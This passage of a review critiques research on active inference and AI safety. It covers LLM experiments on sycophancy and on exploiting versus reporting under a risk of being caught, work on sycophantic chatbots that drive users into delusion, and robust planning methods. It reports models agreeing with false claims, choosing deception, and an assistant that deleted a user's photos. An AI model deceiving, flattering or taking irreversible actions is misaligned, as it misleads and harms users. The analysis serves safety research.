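Xu and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 30,000 trials on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They listed the model's last ten actions and rewards in each prompt instead of retraining it, and treated its use of this history as Bayesian updating.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The researchers prompted it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history for what earned rewards. They varied the two approval rates over a 10 × 10 grid and ran ten trials of 50 steps at each grid point. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of each trial and how often it switched between actions.

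The results resembled the table. When only corrections usually earned approval, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in every family. When only agreement usually earned approval, the models agreed almost all the time. When both usually did, results varied widely between trials, and some models kept agreeing. When neither did, the models switched most often.

This pattern fits the theory, but a much simpler rule would also produce it. The rule has no model of the user and just repeats an action after approval and switches after disapproval. If agreeing and correcting both earn approval 90% of the time, the rule switches on only 10% of steps, so a trial can easily end in a long run of agreement. If both earn approval 20% of the time, the rule switches on 80% of steps. If correcting earns approval 90% of the time and agreeing 20%, the rule corrects in 89% of cases. Xu and colleagues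 compared their theory with an agent that already knows the approval rates, not with a simple learner like this one.

A better test would use a history for which the explanations predict different actions. Suppose the history shows 45 agreements, of which the user approved 27, and five corrections, all of which the user approved. The one-parameter model gives θ* = 27/50 = 0.54 and predicts that the system will agree. A learner that estimates approval separately for each action gets 60% for agreeing and 100% for correcting, so it corrects the user. Researchers could also ask the language model how often it expects approval for each action.

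The deception experiment used the payoffs above, with actions named EXPLOIT and REPORT. The true chance of being caught ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with ten trials of 50 steps for each setting, and the researchers measured how often the model chose EXPLOIT in the last 40% of steps. Three system prompts were meant to set the range of beliefs:

| Prompt | What it told the model | Result |
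|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | It is a "Red Team hacker", puts the risk below 10% and rarely updates, even after failures | Exploited nearly always, even when certain to be caught |
| Conflicted | It is an uncertain decision-maker and should keep its estimate between 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop above 45% |
| Pessimistic | It is a "cautious Security Researcher", puts the risk above 90% and has safety as its "highest priority" | Exploited almost never, even at no risk |

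Xu and colleagues conclude that a system's prior beliefs, not the objective risk, determine whether it is safe. But the prompts supplied those beliefs, and the overconfident prompt also told the model to ignore most contrary evidence. The models' behaviour shows that they follow such instructions. The prompts also changed the model's role, and the pessimistic prompt changed its priorities, so the experiment altered preferences as well as beliefs, which the theory treats separately. The short history may partly explain the conflicted result, because after ten REPORT choices in a row the prompt no longer contains any record of being caught.

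The language models' choices in both experiments are therefore compatible with a subjective model of the kind the theory describes, but neither experiment shows that they have one. Stronger evidence would come from prompts that kept the role and priorities constant and varied only the stated range, or from finding the supposed belief inside the network and changing it.

Xu and colleagues propose Subjective Model Engineering, in which developers limit the beliefs a system can form so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile to it. A false belief would then keep the pessimistic agent safe, but its safety would depend on how much it could gain from deception. If successful deception earned 2,000 points instead of 100, an agent that put the risk at 90% would expect 110 points from deceiving and only 10 from honesty.

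### Well-being as evidence for a person's model

False beliefs about what people want are the concern of Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They start from the active inference view that a person's generative model includes that person's preferences. An AI system that learned the model would therefore know what the person wants. With d for the data a person has at a given time, including their sensations and internal states, they define

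well-being = ln P(d), harm = −ln P(d)

where P is the person's own model. Harm is thus the same quantity as surprise. An AI system is aligned with someone if its behaviour has high evidence, meaning high probability, under that person's model. An assistant that completes a task as its user intended is unsurprising to the user and so counts as aligned.

They sketch an "empathetic" agent that infers another agent's model from what that agent observes and does. It would then choose actions by their expected free energy, preferring outcomes in which the other agent suffers little harm. They use this to express Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

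Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. A rock at rest conforms to a person's expectations and so counts as aligned, but it doesn't help anyone. Agents that understand others well can use that understanding to manipulate them, and even a benevolent agent might tell white lies. An agent might also override a person's explicit orders for that person's good, so Da Costa and colleagues would restrict its power to intervene until it understood people's interests better than people do. The proposal also requires agents that can represent others with different generative models, and no such agents exist yet.

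The definition also carries over the confusion between preferences and forecasts. Suppose a patient with chronic pain has learned to expect pain on 90% of days. If the AI system treats this forecast as part of what should happen according to the patient's model, a day of pain counts as 0.1 nats of harm and a day without pain counts as 2.3. The system therefore has to separate the patient's expectations from her wishes, even though treating expectations as preferences was supposed to make her wishes easy to learn.

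### A person whose false expectations come true

Flattery is a harder case for the definition, because it can make a false belief fit everything a person hears. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion, and a chatbot reports one of two relevant facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports her opinion, inventing a fact if necessary. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

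The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never reached 99% confidence in the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that always flattered. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. Warning users that it might flatter them also helped only partly.

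Da Costa and colleagues' definition can be applied to users who have already made up their minds. Under such a user's model, a report that supports her belief has a probability of 0.6, and one that contradicts it has a probability of 0.4.

| User | Chatbot | Average harm per report |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the truth | Impartial | 0.673 nats |
| Certain of the falsehood | Impartial | 0.754 nats |
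| Certain of the falsehood | Always flatters | 0.511 nats |

The deluded user is better off with flattery than with honest reports. When flattered, she is even better off than someone who knows the truth and hears honest reports.

A longer planning horizon may not stop the system from flattering her, even if the false belief hurts her later. Over 100 reports, flattery reduces her total surprisal by about 24 nats, and one later shock would outweigh this only if her model gave it a probability below about 1 in 37 billion. Even a strong preference for honest advice would not make undetected flattery count against her well-being, because the definition uses only the data that reach her.

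An AI system could instead judge outcomes by the model she would have if she knew the facts. That would favour honesty in this case, but the system would have to decide which of her beliefs are mistaken. Its own false beliefs about the world would lead it to false beliefs about her interests.

### Matching models and assessing agents

Roman Leventov's 2023 online post *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* argues more broadly that alignment means aligning the generative models of humans and AI systems: their methods of reasoning (including ethics), their scientific theories and their beliefs about current facts. If these agree, Leventov expects plans to agree too, so that goals need no separate alignment. A commenter objected that two identical copies of an agent would still compete if there were resources for only one, and Leventov accepted the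 point. Each copy's model predicts that "I" will get the resources, so identical preferences lead to conflict.

It is uncertain whether language models have preferences in this sense. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes them as atypical active inference agents. Training on text resembles perception, and a model's outputs are actions because people publish them or follow their advice. The models mostly lacked a fast feedback loop that would return the effects of these actions to them as training data. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this loop by training models on published outputs, on conversations with users or continuously during use. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and begin changing the world to match their own predictions.

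The prediction needs a further step, because standard training improves a model's predictions of the text it receives but does not reward it for earlier outputs that made this text easier to predict. A closed loop could still reinforce a model's habits, as in a bad bootstrap, without giving it a drive to make the world predictable. In his interview with Filan, Kulveit says that a model trained only to predict text lacks an equivalent of fixed priors, and that later training is meant to hold some of its beliefs fixed, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objects that people can easily undo safety training, which suggests that these beliefs are not very deep. Kulveit agrees that they are shallower than human ones.

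Wilson and colleagues propose using active inference models to assess the agency of AI systems, much as psychiatrists use them to characterise patients. Their measure is empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it observes next. In their example, a simulated agent in a maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other a shock, and the agent cannot leave either side once it enters. At first, left and right offer the same odds, so the agent can distinguish only between visiting the cue and picking a side, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. After seeing the cue, it can tell all three actions apart, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Once it has entered a side, its empowerment is 0 bits.

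Wilson and colleagues treat these as low, intermediate and high levels of agency and suggest different controls for each, from physical constraints to changing the agent's preferences. But one agent passes through all three levels as it moves through the maze, so the measure describes its situation at least as much as its design. The researchers also set the agent's beliefs by hand. For a deployed language model, they would have to infer beliefs and preferences from behaviour or find them inside the network. The method further assumes that the system reasons correctly from whatever model it has.

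## Methods that help an agent act well when its model is wrong

Planning can magnify a model's errors. A planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome from many possible actions, so it tends to favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research on learned world models.

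Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its result on average, and by more when it searches more plans.

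A model can therefore be well calibrated over all plans and still be overconfident about the ones that a planner selects. Wang and colleagues distinguish this problem from a planner ignoring its model's uncertainty estimates. A better planner can use those estimates, but an agent needs other protection when its model is confident in a wrong forecast. The agent can gather more information before it commits itself, plan for the worst case, or change the structure of its model.

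### Seeking more information

Expected free energy gives a plan credit for the information it is expected to provide. Cooper and Velasquez tested whether this helps an agent that is wrong about how accurate its sensors are. They varied the accuracy the agent assumed, kept the true accuracy constant, and gave the agent no way to learn the true value.

The experiments used two tasks, Tiger and Diagnosis. In Tiger, the agent has to identify which of two states it is in. Each time it listens, it loses 1 point and gets the right answer 85% of the time. A correct choice earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 100. In Diagnosis, a patient has one of four conditions, and the agent can use two different yes/no tests repeatedly. Each test is 80% accurate, and each use deducts 1 point. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 50. The comparison agent searched equally far ahead but valued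 information only for its effect on reward. Each setting had 2,500 episodes.

| Task | Believed minus true accuracy | Success with expected free energy | Success with reward-only planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −0.15 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Tiger | 0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Tiger | +0.10 | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis | −0.15 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Diagnosis | 0 | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Diagnosis | +0.10 | 89.0% | 87.9% |

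Cooper and Velasquez describe the decline on Diagnosis as graceful, but they also report that overconfident agents commit too early. Both descriptions fit if "graceful" means only that performance does not collapse. Wrong diagnoses rise from 2.6% to 11.0%, and success drops abruptly, to 88.8% when the agent overestimates accuracy by just 0.05.

This step would appear if the agent repeated each test until one answer led by a fixed margin. With 80% accuracy, an answer that leads by two is right with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 16/17, so both answers are right 88.6% of the time. A lead of three raises this to 96.9%. The agent would need an average of 5.9 tests in total with a lead of two and 9.7 with a lead of three, which match the reported averages for reward-only planning and expected free energy, respectively, when the model is correct. Slight overconfidence would then make the expected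 free energy agent settle for a lead of two. If it believed its tests were 90% accurate, it would expect to be wrong in about 1 diagnosis in 41, but would actually be wrong in about 1 in 9.

The credit for information gives little protection here because the agent calculates it from its own wrong model and so stops too soon, as with the overrated 70% sensor. With a correct model, planning with expected free energy beats reward-only planning on Diagnosis by 8.4 percentage points, a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.34. When both agents overestimate accuracy by 0.10, the lead is 1.1 points (d of about 0.03), which could easily be due to chance. The results therefore offer little support for Cooper and Velasquez's suggestion that the drive to gather information partly compensates for overconfidence.

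They also say that underestimating accuracy leads to excessive testing without greatly harming success. That is true for an error of 0.05, but an error of 0.15 reduces success on Diagnosis to 89.1%, possibly because an agent that expects little from a test is less likely to run it. They advise against using expected free energy when the error exceeds 0.15 in either direction, although they tested overconfidence only up to 0.10.

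Requiring a minimum amount of evidence might work better. A lead of four on each test would give the right diagnosis 99.2% of the time, whatever accuracy the agent assumed. But the extra tests would lower the agent's score. With a correct model, an agent that gave information 100 times the usual weight reached 99.3% success but averaged −3.63 points per episode, compared with −1.50 for an agent using expected free energy.

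Seeking information can repair the model itself only if the faulty part is adjustable, as it was for Waldeck's agents.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also choose actions that would still work if its model were somewhat wrong. Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, including Friston, developed one such method, DR-FREE, in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (2025).

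DR-FREE separates two things that active inference usually combines in the generative model. The "trained model", p̄, predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The "generative model", q, is a reference that the agent tries to make its behaviour resemble. q can describe how states change over time, but in the main rover experiments it encodes only the goal. If the environment differs from p̄, the model is wrong, but it may differ from q only because the rover has not reached its goal yet.

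The method works as follows for each state x and action u:

1. The agent starts with its trained model's prediction of the next state, p̄(x′|x, u).
2. It considers every possible environment p for which KL[p ‖ p̄] is no greater than a radius η(x, u). These environments form a KL ball around the trained model.
3. It finds the highest free energy that any environment in the ball could produce, which is the maximum of KL[p ‖ q] plus the expected future cost. Call this W(x, u).
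4. It chooses u with a probability proportional to q(u|x) exp(−c(u) − W(x, u)), where c(u) is the cost of the action itself.

The ball contains infinitely many environments, but Shafiei and colleagues prove that the agent can find W by minimising a convex function of a single number. The agent needs to know how bad the worst case is, but it doesn't have to identify the environment that causes it.

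Suppose a delivery robot's trained model predicts a 1% chance of collision on a short route and 2% on a long one. A robot that trusts the model takes the short route. But suppose the robot has rarely used that route, so the ball for the short route has a radius of 0.5 nats, compared with 0.05 for the long one. In the worst environment in each ball, the chance of collision is 22% on the short route and 8% on the long one, so a robot that plans for the worst collision risk takes the long route.

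If the trained model instead gave a collision zero probability, no finite radius would help. KL[p ‖ p̄] is infinite for any environment where an event ruled out by the trained model can happen, so the ball excludes all such environments. The method also excludes outcomes that q rules out, because they would make the free energy infinite. DR-FREE can therefore protect an agent whose model underestimates the probability of a hazard, but not one whose model sets that probability to zero.

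### Rovers trained on biased data

Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on small wheeled rovers that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles in a 3 × 2 metre area. They corrupted the training data by adding a tenth of the rover's current position, measured from the centre of the area, to each recorded next position. At one metre from the centre, this adds 10 cm to an actual movement of less than 1 cm, and more data of the same kind could not correct the error.

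In simulation, the rover with DR-FREE reached the goal from every starting position. The comparison agent also minimised free energy but treated the trained model as correct. It hit obstacles unless the shortest path was clear, and planning further ahead did not help. Given an accurate trained model, the rover succeeded even with a radius of zero, which suggests that the faulty model caused the failures. DR-FREE also worked on a physical rover, taking about 0.22 seconds per computation.

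The researchers also compared DR-FREE with maximum diffusion (MaxDiff), a method that encourages an agent to explore widely. MaxDiff's success rate depended heavily on its settings. It reached 100% with some settings but fell when the agent planned too far ahead, possibly because the agent was relying on a wrong model for longer. For the direct comparison, the researchers chose a planning horizon of two steps, where MaxDiff did worst. DR-FREE succeeded consistently with a reference q built from the same settings, so it was less sensitive to poor settings, but the comparison does not show that it beats a well-tuned MaxDiff.

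A harder test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 29 state variables and eight controls. The researchers trained a model of the robot on 10,000 data points from random actions and ran 30 episodes with each method. DR-FREE had the highest average return and never ended an episode early by entering a state that the simulator counts as a failure. The agent that trusted its model failed in 6% of episodes, MaxDiff in 20%, and a third method, which plans by sampling possible action sequences, in 23%. With 30 episodes, 6% is only about two failures, so this is weak evidence that planning for the worst case prevented them.

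### Choosing the radius

DR-FREE's guarantee applies only if the real environment lies inside the ball, and the designer has to supply its radius. In the rover experiments, Shafiei and colleagues set the radius to KL[q ‖ p̄], up to a limit of 100, so that it grew with the rover's distance from the goal. They interpret this as the agent becoming more confident as it approaches its destination. But the error they added to the data grew with distance from the centre of the area, so the radius did not measure how wrong the model was.

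A larger radius can be less safe. As the radius grows, it outweighs the other costs, and the agent favours the actions with the smallest radius. In one test, increasing the radius by 50% sent the rover straight towards the goal and into an obstacle.

Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a robot arm in *Learning-Based Robust Control*. They multiplied the radius by different factors and ran five trials with each:

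| Radius multiplier | Average cost relative to the best setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

On this task, the method made the arm more efficient but did not raise its success rate, which was already 100% without it.

Their version combines DR-FREE with MaxDiff and learns both the environment's behaviour and the costs from experience. To allow for errors in the costs, the designer adds Δ²/(2σ²) to the radius, where Δ is the largest possible error in the cost of a step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise the model assumes in the cost. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, this version reached the goal in 18 of 20 test runs, compared with 6 of 20 for MaxDiff. The researchers also trained a policy in simulation and transferred it to a real arm, which picked up a cube and lifted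 it over an obstacle without further tuning. They describe two runs on the real arm and don't compare the results with another method.

### When the reference itself is uncertain

Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026) reverse the problem in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*. They take the environment's behaviour as known and put the ball around q. The agent plans for whichever reference in the ball differs most from the behaviour its actions would produce. If q encodes a goal, this amounts to planning with an uncertain goal.

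The worst case is harder to find here because the problem is no longer convex. The researchers give an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, and their proof sketch shows that it approaches a point where no small change looks better. In a non-convex problem, such a point might not be the true worst case.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to hold upright. The reference encoded only the upright target, and the radius increased with the pendulum's speed and the force applied. The agent stabilised the pendulum across 100 simulations. The test had no comparison agent, so it does not show whether allowing for uncertainty in q made any difference.

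### Changing the model's structure

An agent with a misspecified model needs a different model, not just better parameter values. In their work on structure learning, Da Costa and colleagues compare models by their evidence, the probability that each gives to the data d after averaging over its unknowns, η. Its logarithm is

ln P(d) = E_P(η|d)[ln P(d|η)] − KL[P(η|d) ‖ P(η)]

The first term, accuracy, measures how well the model fits the data after learning from them. The second, complexity, measures how far the agent had to move from its prior beliefs to achieve that fit. An extra parameter is justified only if it improves accuracy by more than it adds to complexity.

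Suppose a robot sometimes drifts to the left or right. A simple model fixes the chance of drifting left at one half. A flexible model leaves the chance unknown and starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Complexity | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 drifts to the left | Simple | −6.93 | 0 | −6.93 |
| 7 of 10 drifts to the left | Flexible | −6.55 | 0.64 | −7.19 |
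| 70 of 100 drifts to the left | Simple | −69.31 | 0 | −69.31 |
| 70 of 100 drifts to the left | Flexible | −61.58 | 1.68 | −63.26 |

After ten drifts, the evidence slightly favours the simple model, by 1.3 to 1. After 100 drifts in the same proportion, it favours the flexible model by about 430 to 1.

Fitting every candidate model separately would be expensive. Bayesian model reduction avoids this by fitting one flexible model and then calculating how the evidence would change under a different prior:

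P_new(d) / P_old(d) = E_P_old(η|d)[P_new(η) / P_old(η)]

The agent can compute the average from the posterior it already has, without repeating the inference. In the drift example, replacing the flexible prior with one concentrated at one half gives a ratio of 1.29 after ten drifts and 0.0023 after 100. An agent that simplified its model after ten drifts would discard a parameter it later needed. Da Costa and colleagues therefore recommend reducing a model only after collecting enough data. They suggest updating beliefs about states most often, then parameters, then structure, and simplifying the model least often.

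Bayesian model reduction can only remove parts of a model, so to add a missing cause the agent has to search for new structures. The number of possible structures grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Three variables can form 25 causal networks without loops, while ten can form more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Several networks may also fit the data equally well, so Da Costa and colleagues advise keeping more than one candidate.

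*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns arcade games from pixels. The agent makes the search manageable by assuming that the world consists of objects that move and interact. It uses several mixture models, which explain data as coming from distinct groups. One identifies objects and adds components when new ones appear. Another learns common types of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns how objects, actions and rewards affect one another.

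The agent was tested on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games with a limit of 10,000 interactions per game. Da Costa and colleagues report that it mastered arcade games within this limit and used data, computation and parameters far more efficiently than deep reinforcement learning. They cite the agent as a working example of their structure-learning principles.

However, the games suited the agent's assumptions. Their designers used single-coloured shapes to focus on how the agent models movement and control, so identifying objects was much easier than in ordinary video. The result is good evidence that a model that can grow learns quickly when its basic assumptions are right, but weaker evidence about whether such an agent could discover that its assumptions were wrong.

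### False beliefs and unwanted preferences

All of these methods can help with false beliefs about the world, within the limits described above. The assistant that deleted a user's photographs because it wrongly believed a backup existed could have checked for the backup first. It could also have planned for the possibility that the backup was missing, if its trained model gave this some probability. If its model had no way to represent a failed backup, it could have learned to represent one.

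When an assistant has false beliefs about what the user wants, asking the user helps only if the assistant's model includes the user's wishes and uses the answer as evidence about them. Structure learning could add those wishes to the model, and Da Costa and colleagues' proposal for alignment depends on this step. Planning with an uncertain q could also make the assistant more cautious about its goal, but that caution would cover only goals close to the one it started with.

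None of the methods corrects an unwanted preference. Wang and colleagues distinguish a planner that underestimates the cost of a hazard from one whose objective leaves the hazard out, and better predictions help only the first. Jesawada and colleagues' method allows for cost errors up to a size the designer specifies, but it does not identify the correct costs.
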